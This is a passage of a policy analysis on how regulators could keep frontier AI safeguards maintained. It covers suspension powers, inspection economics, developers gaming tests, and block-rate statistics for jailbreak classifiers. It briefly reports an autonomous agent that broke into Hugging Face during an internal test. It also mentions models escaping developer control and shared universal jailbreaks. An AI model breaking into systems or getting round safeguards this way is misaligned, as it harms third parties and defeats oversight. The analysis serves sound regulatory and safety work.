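Two other Californian bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers gain a defence against some lawsuits. These bodies could also withdraw a certificate, so a developer that let its safeguards slip could lose that defence but keep selling. This is a milder consequence than suspension and probably easier to impose. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state.

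### Conditions that companies set for themselves

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, that it would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

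A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops, its less careful competitors will carry on and may take its customers. But this argument is strongest when competition is fiercest, which is also when a company most needs a constraint. A regulator can apply the same condition to every competitor, while a company can bind only itself, and only until it changes its mind.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment of a model with "High" capability, meaning that it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. But OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

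Developers sometimes hold a model back under these policies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that each model must pass before employees can use it for practical work, and another before public release. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting its safety standards required more time. But OpenAI's own committees oversee these decisions, and Blockport reports that the company's head of safety systems, information security chief and general counsel are among those who can propose changes to its governance framework. To turn such a policy into an upkeep condition, a regulator would have to prevent the developer from loosening it on its own.

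### Proposals for a power to stop a model

*Certified Safe* proposes that developers get a regulator's permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would receive a "deployment card" stating the conditions under which the developer could deploy it.

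The itemised list is the most useful part for upkeep because, if someone discovers a new jailbreak, the regulator could repeat only the experiment that covers the affected filter, without reopening the whole approval. But the list would be difficult to write, and *Certified Safe* includes both the list of requirements and the design of reliable experiments among its main challenges.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, a single-author preprint, tries to turn the decision into a formula. He objects that assessments under the EU AI Act rely on documents and happen only occasionally. His AI Deployment Authorisation Score gives each system five scores from 0 to 100, for risk (R), alignment with what its users and regulators intend (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). The system may operate only if

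min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold for that country and use. In other words, the lowest score decides. Suppose the threshold is 80, and a system scores 95 on four measures and 70 on human control. Its average is 90, but it fails, because good records can't make up for a broken off switch. For safety-critical uses, the bottom of each score's margin of error must also reach the threshold, so a score of 84 give or take 6 fails too.

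An authorisation certificate would expire, and the authority could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident or a change in the model's behaviour. These terms fit an upkeep condition well. However, Saparning defines R as the probability and severity of harm and E as the size of the effects on others, so a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily. The formula works only if both scales are reversed, so that 100 means the least harm. He also leaves the hardest part, turning something like human control into a number, to standard tests. Each piece of evidence would carry a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change, but the fingerprint can't show that the original evidence was right.

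A British parliamentary committee has proposed a regulator with broad powers. The UK has no law on the safety of the most capable models, and its AI Security Institute tests them only when companies cooperate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that cooperation doesn't guarantee that testers can access a model before release, or that anyone will act if the company and government testers disagree about its safety.

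The committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, the institute to provide technical evidence, and a new, separate regulator to enforce the requirements. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the regulator's proposed powers: requiring independent verification of safety claims, pausing high-risk training, delaying or prohibiting deployment, and suspending services whose risks the company can't control. The power to suspend services matters most for upkeep because it applies to models already on sale. These are recommendations, and the committee wants the government to introduce a bill in the next parliamentary session.

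American proposals differ a great deal in what would trigger government action and who would take it:

- Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September 2026 that would let Washington block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official license private verifiers and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its two sponsors, gives the official 180 days to write rules on these points and on when a change to a model is substantial.
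- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.
- Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act would make AI companies obtain a charter, much as banks do, and renew it every ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

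The FRONTIER Act's rule on substantial changes could do more for the upkeep of safeguards than the shutdown powers, because it could determine when a developer must retest. Jayapal's quarterly certificates set a regular schedule, but executives would be vouching for their own companies. Even an honest executive could certify a filter that no longer works if the company's tests are out of date.

None of these was law at the start of December, and the details may change. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws.

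### Models used inside the company

A developer can run a model for its own staff long before selling it, or without ever selling it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues call this internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), and expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first. Developers especially want to use such systems for AI research, since faster research can help them pull further ahead of competitors. The internal version may have fewer safeguards than the public one.

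The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released, but the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing.

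Laws differ on whether deployment includes a company's internal use of its own model. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed texts from the United States and the EU, and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly include internal use. The preamble to the EU AI Act exempts some purely internal uses of a company's own general-purpose model, but not if the model is among the most capable, those with systemic risk. California's SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, but separately requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

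Changing the definition is easier than enforcing it, because anyone can test a public chatbot, but a regulator may not know that an internal model exists. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use among its main enforcement problems. Suspending a product could also leave the more dangerous version running inside the company, where engineers could keep using it to build the next model. A suspension order should therefore state whether employees can continue to use the model, and for what.

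Support for rules that cover companies' internal use of AI models has grown. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, along with evaluators embedded in the companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools. An inspector could check the records from this kind of monitoring if the law gave the inspector access to them.

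### Published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. As with stolen weights, the developer's classifier and account checks no longer apply, and a person with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't repair a safeguard on somebody else's computer and usually doesn't know who has a copy.

An order to withdraw the model would still require the developer to take the files off its website, and companies that run the model for paying customers might have to stop. But the order wouldn't affect existing private copies, including those in other countries. The British committee observes that Chinese developers are publishing more and more such models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

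An upkeep condition depends on being able to withdraw the permission, so it has little effect once a model's weights are published. The regulator has to make the important decision before publication and assume that skilled people will remove whatever safeguards they can. The World Internet Conference report similarly recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the consequences may be hard to reverse. A regulator could also require the developer to offer the model through its own computers for several months before publishing the weights. If serious misuse appeared in that time, the developer could still withdraw the model.

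Published weights also limit how strict a regulator can be with other models. If a suspended chatbot has a downloadable competitor that is almost as capable, malicious users can switch to it, while ordinary customers lose a product they rely on. The case for suspending a model is stronger when it can do something dangerous that no model with published weights can.

### The objection to a single licensing body

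Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, opposes giving one agency the power to license AI. He argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of such a general technology are too varied for any single body to understand. He also expects political pressure from both the AI industry and groups that oppose AI, and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power. He supports requiring developers to disclose more, funding government testing of national security risks, and having a network of private organisations inspect developers to check their claims about safeguards.

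His point about scope is a strong objection to having an agency certify an entire model as safe, but a weaker objection to a condition on one named safeguard. Officials who check whether a filter blocks help with biological weapons need to know about biology and filters, but don't need a view on deepfakes or unemployment. Different agencies could also oversee different safeguards.

Political pressure is a harder problem, because a licensing agency could become a convenient way to punish a company. The government suspended Fable 5 while it was in a separate dispute with Anthropic. But the US government gained much of this power without an agency when officials approved GPT-5.6's customers one at a time under secret criteria. Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, warned that classified testing could become licensing in all but name. He preferred mostly unclassified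 testing by a civilian agency.

The best reply to Ball is ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, which accepts private inspectors but not as a replacement for government. It argues that an independent market for checking AI developers doesn't exist yet, so the government has to do the checking at first. The government could gradually hand this work to private organisations it has approved, but should always keep the authority to act. ARI also wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for pausing or restricting a model in the most serious cases. If nobody has the power to restrict a model, its developer can carry on as before even after inspectors find that a filter has failed. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law has this weakness. As Mowshowitz's post quotes it, the government would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend changes, but could not "approve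 or block deployments".

Dividing the power to halt a model between an agency and a court would reduce the danger of abuse. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only by persuading a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A judge is harder to pressure than an agency whose head the president can fire. But the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

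That standard is sensible for shutting down a model but much too high for responding to a failed filter. If a classifier that used to block 99 percent of trial attacks now blocks 80 percent, officials can prove the drop but probably can't prove that a disaster is near. A better arrangement would let an agency impose small, temporary limits after a failed test and leave a full shutdown to a judge.

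The table compares the main schemes.

| Scheme | Who can restrict or withdraw | On what condition | Who verifies | Upkeep after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Developer meets its duties and reduces systemic risks | AI Office or experts it appoints | Code signatories update their model reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk certificates (duties postponed) | Notified body | System still meets the Act's requirements | Notified body, though most providers assess themselves | Yes, for certified systems |
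| US order of June 2026, backed by export controls | Commerce Department, in practice | None published | Government, by secret methods | None published |
| White House accord | No public authority | Voluntary commitments | Internal and external auditors | No legal duty |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody, but the attorney general can seek penalties | Developer follows its own framework | Developer discloses evidence and the state can check claims | Incident reports, and a new report after substantial changes |
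| Company policies | The company | Standards the company can rewrite | Mainly the company | As long as the policy lasts |
| *Certified Safe* (proposal) | Regulator | Requirements listed for each model | Regulator checks the developer's experiments | Continuing safety measures |
| AI Deployment Authorisation Score (proposal) | Certifying authority | Every score reaches its threshold | Standard tests and recorded evidence | Certificates expire, and the authority can revoke them |
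| *Guardrails for growth* (proposal) | New UK regulator | Risk limits set by ministers | Independent verifiers | Regulator can suspend a service |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident | Companies report incidents within 15 days | Company must keep the ability to shut down |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of very large harm | Registered outside evaluators | Regular outside reviews |

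## When keeping a safeguard costs a developer less than letting it lapse

The power to suspend a model protects the public only if developers expect a lapse to cost them more than it saves. Economists have studied the same problem in pollution rules, and *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) surveys the results. In the simplest model, a factory buys pollution-control equipment if it costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. An AI developer faces a similar choice, except that the penalty is a suspension, the test of its safeguards can give the wrong answer, and officials may not act on the result.

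### The developer's weekly sum

Suppose letting a safeguard lapse saves the developer s each week in computing power, staff, and business from customers who would have left because of a strict filter. The chance of an inspection in any week is q. An inspection catches a lapsed safeguard with probability d and wrongly fails a sound one with probability f. A failed inspection leads to suspension with probability r. The suspension lasts k weeks, and each week costs the developer v.

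A developer that lets the safeguard lapse can expect suspensions to cost it qdrkv a week on average. A developer that keeps the safeguard up pays s, and also loses qfrkv a week on average because of wrong results. Leaving aside other costs, upkeep is cheaper when

s < q(d − f)rkv

In this made-up example, letting a safeguard lapse saves a developer $2 million a week. Each week there is a 5 percent chance of an inspection. Inspectors fail 60 percent of lapsed safeguards and wrongly fail 10 percent of sound ones, so a lapse raises the chance of failing an inspection by 50 percentage points. A suspension lasts three weeks and costs $100 million a week, or $300 million in total. If officials suspend after every failure, upkeep avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × $300 million = $7.5 million a week, well above the $2 million saved by a lapse. If they suspend after only one failure in five,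 with the same test and written penalty, upkeep avoids an expected loss of only $1.5 million a week, and the developer saves money by letting the safeguard lapse.

### Doubtful threats

With these numbers, officials have to act on more than about 27 percent of failed tests before upkeep costs the developer less than simply letting the safeguard lapse. They may well hesitate to take a popular product away from everyone for three weeks. A shorter suspension can therefore deter more if they are more willing to impose it. A three-week suspension with a 20 percent chance of being imposed costs the developer an average of 60 per failed test, while a one-week suspension with a 90 percent chance costs 90, which is just enough to make upkeep the cheaper choice.

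Developers can also spend money to make suspension less likely. Heyes's survey quotes William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, as saying that companies challenged four out of five of his decisions in court. The survey describes a model in which stricter pollution standards make violators pollute more. Stricter standards raise the potential fines, so violators spend more on lawyers. The lawyers get the fines reduced, so the firm saves less by cleaning up. This result depends on particular assumptions about the fines, but a developer with 300 million dollars at stake can afford lawyers.

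Suspending one developer may make the threat of suspension more believable to the others. Shimshack and Ward (2002), who studied water pollution by American paper mills, note that a regulator may gain credibility with all firms by penalizing one. Consistent with this, OpenAI was willing to let officials approve GPT-5.6's customers after the government had forced Fable 5 offline. But the Fable 5 order had no published condition. If a developer thinks it could lose access whether or not its filter works, that risk gives it no reason to maintain the filter. For a suspension to encourage upkeep, other developers need to see that the suspended company failed a test they can pass.

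### False failures

A sound safeguard might fail a test because testers mistake a harmless chemistry explanation for dangerous help. In the example, this happens in one week out of 200, or about once every four years. The resulting suspensions cost the honest developer 1.5 a week on average, almost as much as the safeguard itself.

False failures also weaken the incentive to be honest. If inspectors wrongly failed half of all sound safeguards, the right side of the inequality would fall from 7.5 to 1.5, and upkeep would cost more than letting the safeguard lapse, even if suspension were certain. If sound and lapsed safeguards failed inspection equally often, no penalty could make upkeep worthwhile.

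Heyes's survey points out that when compliant firms can be wrongly failed, they may respond by doing more than the rule requires. A chatbot developer could make its filter even stricter, blocking more nurses and biology students.

The regulator could instead suspend only after two failed tests. If the errors in the two tests are independent, a sound safeguard fails both 1 percent of the time and a lapsed one 36 percent. The right side is then 5.25, still well above 2, and the honest developer's losses from wrong results fall from 1.5 a week to 0.15. This trade seems well worth making unless the developer games the test.

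### Adding gaming

Suppose the developer can let the safeguard lapse and spend 0.3 a week on making it look sound, for instance by tuning the filter to the attacks that inspectors usually try. Inspectors then catch the lapse only 20 percent of the time. If every lapse they catch leads to suspension, upkeep costs 3.5 a week, an undisguised lapse costs 9.0 and a disguised lapse costs 3.3, so the developer chooses the disguised lapse.

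The table shows the weekly cost of each choice under different arrangements, in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Upkeep | Plain lapse | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain suspension after a failed test | 3.5 | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| Suspension after one failure in five | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Certain suspension, but only after two failed tests | 2.15 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Certain suspension, twice as many inspections | 5.0 | 18.0 | 6.3 |
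| Certain suspension, inspectors catch 30 percent of gamed lapses | 3.5 | 9.0 | 4.8 |

The two-test rule protects honest developers, but it protects a gaming developer too, since a gamed safeguard rarely fails twice in a row.

A firmer threat of suspension doesn't solve the problem in this example either. If officials suspend after fewer than 5 percent of failures, the developer lets the safeguard lapse without gaming the test. Above 5 percent, gaming the test costs the developer least, even if every failure leads to suspension. A more credible threat therefore only leads the developer to hide the lapse.

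In each of the last two rows of the table, upkeep costs 1.3 a week less than gaming. But doubling the number of inspections also doubles the honest developer's losses from false failures, while a test that is harder to game doesn't increase them. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, reaches a similar conclusion for pollution. A factory might, for example, add clean but useless equipment so that an inspector who samples a few spots is less likely to find the dirty one. If firms can make themselves harder to inspect in this way, more frequent inspections or harsher penalties may increase pollution, so Heyes recommends more thorough inspections instead.

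If developers got good enough at gaming the tests that a lapsed safeguard failed only 10 percent of them, the same as a sound one, gaming would cost 1.7 a week less than upkeep whatever the penalty, so the regulator would have to change the test.

### What the sum leaves out

The developer's calculation doesn't include the harm a lapse might do to other people, so the inequality can predict whether a developer will maintain a safeguard, but not whether the safeguard is worth having. A filter that costs 2 million dollars a week could be worth far more or far less than that to the public.

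Liability and reputation would usually favour upkeep. Gaming costs only 0.2 a week less than upkeep in the main example, so even a small expected bill for lawsuits would reverse the result. But the managers who decide may not bear the company's losses. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) find that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, whether it targets the company or the managers. An executive with a bonus for this year's growth may care little about a suspension next year.

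The cost comparison also assumes that the developer knows about the lapse. A developer that believes its filter works isn't weighing costs, and an inspection helps it mainly by revealing the fault. The problem is harder when the developer finds the fault first. Heyes's survey describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a factory's pollution-control machine sometimes comes unplugged, perhaps by accident. A factory that reports this also has to plug the machine back in. If the penalty for a reported fault is too harsh, factories don't report faults and more machines stay unplugged.

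That is an argument for leniency towards developers that report their own lapses, but Admati and colleagues show that discounts for self-reporting can increase total harm by making misconduct more profitable. In the example, a ten-week lapse saves the developer $20 million, so if it could then confess and pay $5 million, it would still profit by $15 million. A sensible discount policy would make the developer pay at least what it saved, and would fully forgive only faults that it reports and repairs as soon as they appear.

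### Watching past violators more closely

In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Harrington (1988) tried to explain why American factories mostly obeyed pollution rules even though regulators rarely punished violations. In Connecticut, for example, regulators recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average fine of $221.

In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. Firms in the lax group face few inspections and small fines or none. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the strict group, which has more inspections and larger fines, and it can return only after an inspection finds it complying. By complying, a firm in the strict group avoids a fine and may also return to the lax group, so the regulator can get more compliance than the fines alone would produce.

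In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the idea on 114 students playing for money. In the strict group, players faced a 50 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 300 if they had broken the rules. In one version of the game, complying cost 200, which was more than the average fine of 150. But a player who complied also had a 45 percent chance of returning to the lax group, where breaking the rules cost only 10 on average. In theory, players should always have complied in the strict group and never in the lax one. They complied 63 percent of the time in the strict group and 11 percent in the lax group. The chance of returning to the lax group evidently encouraged compliance, though less reliably than in theory.

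The 11 percent is a serious problem for AI. Harrington's scheme works because firms in the lax group can break the rules at little cost, which gives firms a reason to return to it. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) shows that sorting firms into two groups gives a regulator no advantage if it wants full compliance. A regulator that can't accept any lapse in a filter against biological weapons therefore needs ordinary inspections that are strict enough, without the two groups, to make keeping the filter cost a developer less than letting it lapse.

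The scheme also saves inspections, but this matters much less for a regulator overseeing six AI developers than for one overseeing thousands of factories. Harrington assumes that firms are identical and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. In a reply, Raymond (1999) shows that the result may not hold without these assumptions. AI developers differ a great deal, and only they know what their safeguards cost.

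It isn't clear that repeat violators should get harsher treatment. Shimshack and Ward (2018) point out that a regulator trying to reduce violations should focus on the firms most likely to respond, and a frequent violator may just have high costs. Inspection errors make harsh treatment riskier. Cason and Gangadharan describe a version with a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. If inspections sometimes fail honest firms, every firm eventually ends up in that group. In the main AI example, a developer with a sound safeguard has about a 65 percent chance of failing at least one inspection within four years.

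Closer checks after a failed test still make sense, because the failure is evidence that something may be wrong. They should add to an already adequate level of ordinary inspection, and the developer needs a way to return to that level.

A large AI company has many safeguards, so a regulator could also bargain across them. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggest that a regulator may tolerate violations in one area to get compliance in another. Suppose each of two rules costs 15 to obey and the maximum penalty for breaking each is 10. The firm will break both and pay 20. If the regulator offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm will accept because it then pays only 15. This could be useful if one safeguard matters far more than the rest. But if the firm would have obeyed both rules anyway, the bargain halves its compliance, and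 a regulator that doesn't know the firm's costs can't rule this out.

### Random and scheduled inspections

A developer that knows the inspection date can tighten its filter the day before. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) study when this sort of problem makes random inspections better than scheduled ones. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. Inspections reveal the true quality to the public, and the firm's income depends on its reputation.

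The firm makes an effort only if the next inspection is likely to come before its quality changes again. Varas and colleagues express this as the average value of

e^(−(ρ + λ)T)

where T is the time until the next inspection, λ is the speed at which quality changes, and ρ is the rate at which the firm discounts future income. This value has to stay above a certain threshold at all times.

Without discounting, if a safeguard changes slowly, over about 100 weeks, the value of upkeep just after an inspection is 0.82 when the next inspection is due in exactly 20 weeks and 0.83 when inspections come at random every 20 weeks on average, so the timing hardly matters. If the safeguard can change within a week, the value is practically zero just after a scheduled inspection, but with random inspections it stays at about 0.05 every week. That may still be too low, but it is much better than nothing.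 Aircraft wear is closer to the slow case, but a developer can change a filter's cutoff in minutes, so careful upkeep today does little for a test scheduled months away.

Scheduled inspections have an advantage when the regulator mainly wants information. A firm that has just passed probably still has high quality, so the regulator would learn little by checking it again immediately. When effort and information both matter, the best policy in the model gives each firm a fixed break after an inspection. At the end of the break, the regulator inspects some of the firms, and the others then face a constant chance of inspection.

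Several of the model's assumptions don't suit AI. Customers can't easily tell whether a chatbot would block a request about nerve agents, and many would prefer a looser filter, so upkeep may not improve a developer's reputation. Real tests also miss lapses. The model also assumes that the regulator sticks to its inspection policy. A regulator overseeing hundreds of firms can do this by inspecting a fixed share every month, but if there are only six, officials could keep putting off an awkward visit to a powerful company and claim that its turn hadn't come up. A lottery run by another body would make that harder.

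The case for random inspections doesn't depend entirely on reputation, though. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an employer who fires an agent if an inspection catches the agent shirking, which is closer to losing a permission. In that model, random inspections are best when work mainly delays breakdowns, as maintaining a safeguard does, and scheduled inspections are best when work mainly speeds up breakthroughs. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) also finds that random monitoring works best for motivating lasting effort, with immediate dismissal when it turns up bad news.

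Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, reach the opposite conclusion for a firm that has an incentive to report its own lapses. In their model, scheduled inspections achieve the most compliance, and inspections pause while the firm admits that it isn't complying. The theory therefore supports surprise inspections for AI filters mainly because developers can change the filters quickly and may hide the changes. Evidence from actual inspections is needed to show how much surprise achieves in practice. In any case, a long break after a passed test looks unwise, because the developer may release a new model the following week.

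### Effort moves to the safeguard that the regulator measures

Workers paid for each item they produce may neglect the factory's machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use this example to explain why employers often avoid strong rewards even when they can measure part of a job well. In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, so a larger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

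An upkeep condition can weaken the safeguards it doesn't test, even if the developer doesn't cheat. Suppose a developer has ten engineers working on its classifier and ten looking for suspicious accounts. If the regulator tests only the classifier, the developer may move five engineers from accounts to the classifier. The classifier improves and the developer passes the test, but somebody who spreads an attack over dozens of accounts is now less likely to get caught.

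This depends on the two tasks competing for the same people. A large developer can afford to hire more engineers, so the problem should be smaller over several years than in the weeks before a major release, when everyone with the right experience is already busy.

The advice to use weaker rewards is harder to apply to AI. An employer in the model controls everything the worker gains from the job, but a regulator controls only the penalty for a failed safeguard. Customers and investors reward the developer for releasing better AI systems sooner. If the regulator reduced its penalty to protect the other safeguards, engineers might work on the next release instead of maintaining those safeguards.

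Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies look more useful. An employer can encourage a task by restricting the activities that compete with it. A regulator could forbid a developer to release a new version until it had checked all its important safeguards, including the ones without a numerical test. Work on safeguards would then speed up the release. They also find that employers should assign easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers. A developer could therefore give account monitoring its own staff and budget, which the classifier team couldn't draw on before a test.

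### A few developers in a race

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes competition in AI as a collective action problem, because each company has an incentive to build faster than the others. This race makes suspension more costly, because customers who switch to a competitor may never return. If these permanent losses added 200 to the cost of a three-week suspension, upkeep in the main example would cost 4.5 a week and gaming 5.3, so the developer would keep its safeguard. But officials may be more reluctant to suspend a leading company when it would do that much damage. If they suspended after only half of all failures, upkeep would cost 3.25 a week and gaming only 2.8.

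The race between developers also affects how much one saves by letting a safeguard lapse. Suppose that of the $2 million saved each week, $0.5 million is computing power and staff, and $1.5 million comes from keeping customers who would otherwise leave for a competitor with a looser filter. If all the competitors keep their filters equally strict, those customers have much less reason to leave. With the original $300 million suspension, upkeep then costs only $2.0 million a week, while gaming the tests still costs $3.3 million. If the competitors are gaming their tests and running looser filters, upkeep costs $3.5 million again and gaming is cheaper.

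Under the same inspections and penalties, developers may have good reason to maintain their filters or good reason to cheat, depending on whether they trust one another to maintain them. A regulator can influence the outcome by testing all the competitors at about the same time and publishing the results. The test must be hard enough to game that developers believe a competitor that passes is maintaining its filters.

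## Turning "the safeguard is maintained" into a testable condition

A rule that tells a developer to "maintain its safeguards" gives an inspector nothing to test. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a 2025 guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends five steps that would make it testable:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop, and what it is assuming.
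2. It lists the safeguards it will use.
3. It gathers evidence that they work, with outsiders running some of the tests or reviewing the results.
4. It plans regular retests after release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, preferably after showing its reasoning to outsiders.

The first step in AISI's guide turns a rule for users into a requirement for the developer. If a usage policy forbids customers to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the matching requirement is that the safeguards prevent them from doing so, and a tester can try to show that the safeguards fail. AISI wrote the guide for developers who make the final decision themselves, so under an upkeep condition the regulator would have to take over that decision, which is the fifth step.

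After Claude Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. For example, they should block all requests for ransomware but allow ordinary debugging. They should also block searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. An inspector can check the ransomware rule with a set of trial requests. The vulnerability rule is much harder to check because the inspector needs to know what other widely available models can currently find easily.

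### Four kinds of indicator

| Indicator | Example | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of requests that the classifier screens | The safeguard is running | Whether it stops anything dangerous |
| Resistance | Share of trial attacks blocked, or hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak | How well the safeguard stood up to these testers | Attacks that nobody tried |
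| Repair | Time from the report of a jailbreak to a working fix | How quickly the developer reacts | Jailbreaks that nobody reported |
| Procedure | Retests after each update, complete records | The developer did the required work | Whether the work did any good |

Coverage is the easiest to check, but an average can hide a serious gap. If a classifier screens 97 percent of all requests and the other 3 percent all come through one partner company's website, an attacker can use that website to avoid screening. The regulator should therefore set the requirement separately for every route to the model, including any service that lets customers retrain it.

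Full coverage is weak evidence that a safeguard protects against misuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes systems that answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A classifier could have screened all of those requests and still let them through.

### What a block rate can prove

Suppose testers try 300 attacks and the classifier blocks them all. If each attack has the same chance p of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that n attacks all fail is

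(1 − p)ⁿ

A classifier that fails on 1 percent of attacks has about a 5 percent chance of stopping all 300 in a test. If a classifier does stop all 300, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent. In general, n attacks without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

The next table shows what an attacker could still achieve if the true failure rate were at that limit.

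| Attacks tested, all blocked | Failure rate supported | Attacker's chance in 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% | Up to 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | Up to 10% | Up to 63% |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% | Up to 1% | Up to 10% |

If a safeguard blocks 99 percent of attacks, an attacker with 100 independent tries would probably get through. To keep that attacker's chance below 5 percent, the failure rate has to be about 0.05 percent, and testers would need to see nearly 6,000 blocked attacks in a row to support a claim that it is that low.

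The same arithmetic explains why a regulator can't directly test the outcome it cares about most. A safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues treats a system as too risky if it has at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Confirming by observation that a system is below that threshold would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. The regulator therefore has to test individual safeguards and rely on an argument about how they reduce the larger risk.

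Block rates are better at showing that a safeguard has got worse. If a classifier used to let 10 of 1,000 trial attacks through and an updated version lets 30 through, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But a drop in the block rate from 99.9 to 99.7 percent would mean three failures instead of one, which could easily be chance, so a regulator that wants to detect drops that small needs a much larger test.

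### Attackers who learn

Real attempts aren't independent, so the calculation can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger if the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same request, since repeating a blocked request 100 times then achieves nothing. But a serious attacker learns from each refusal and changes the wording, so the calculation can understate the danger because his fiftieth try has a better chance than his first.

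The test may also contain less evidence than it seems to. If the 3,000 trial attacks are 30 ideas, each worded 100 ways, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have only 30 independent results. By the 3/n rule, a perfect score then supports the claim that the failure rate is below 10 percent, not below 0.1 percent.

The biggest problem is that jailbreaks can be shared. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak, a failure rate of 0.1 percent may jump close to 100 percent for anyone who copies it. A block rate measured the week before does not predict this jump. AISI reports that the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide.

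### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

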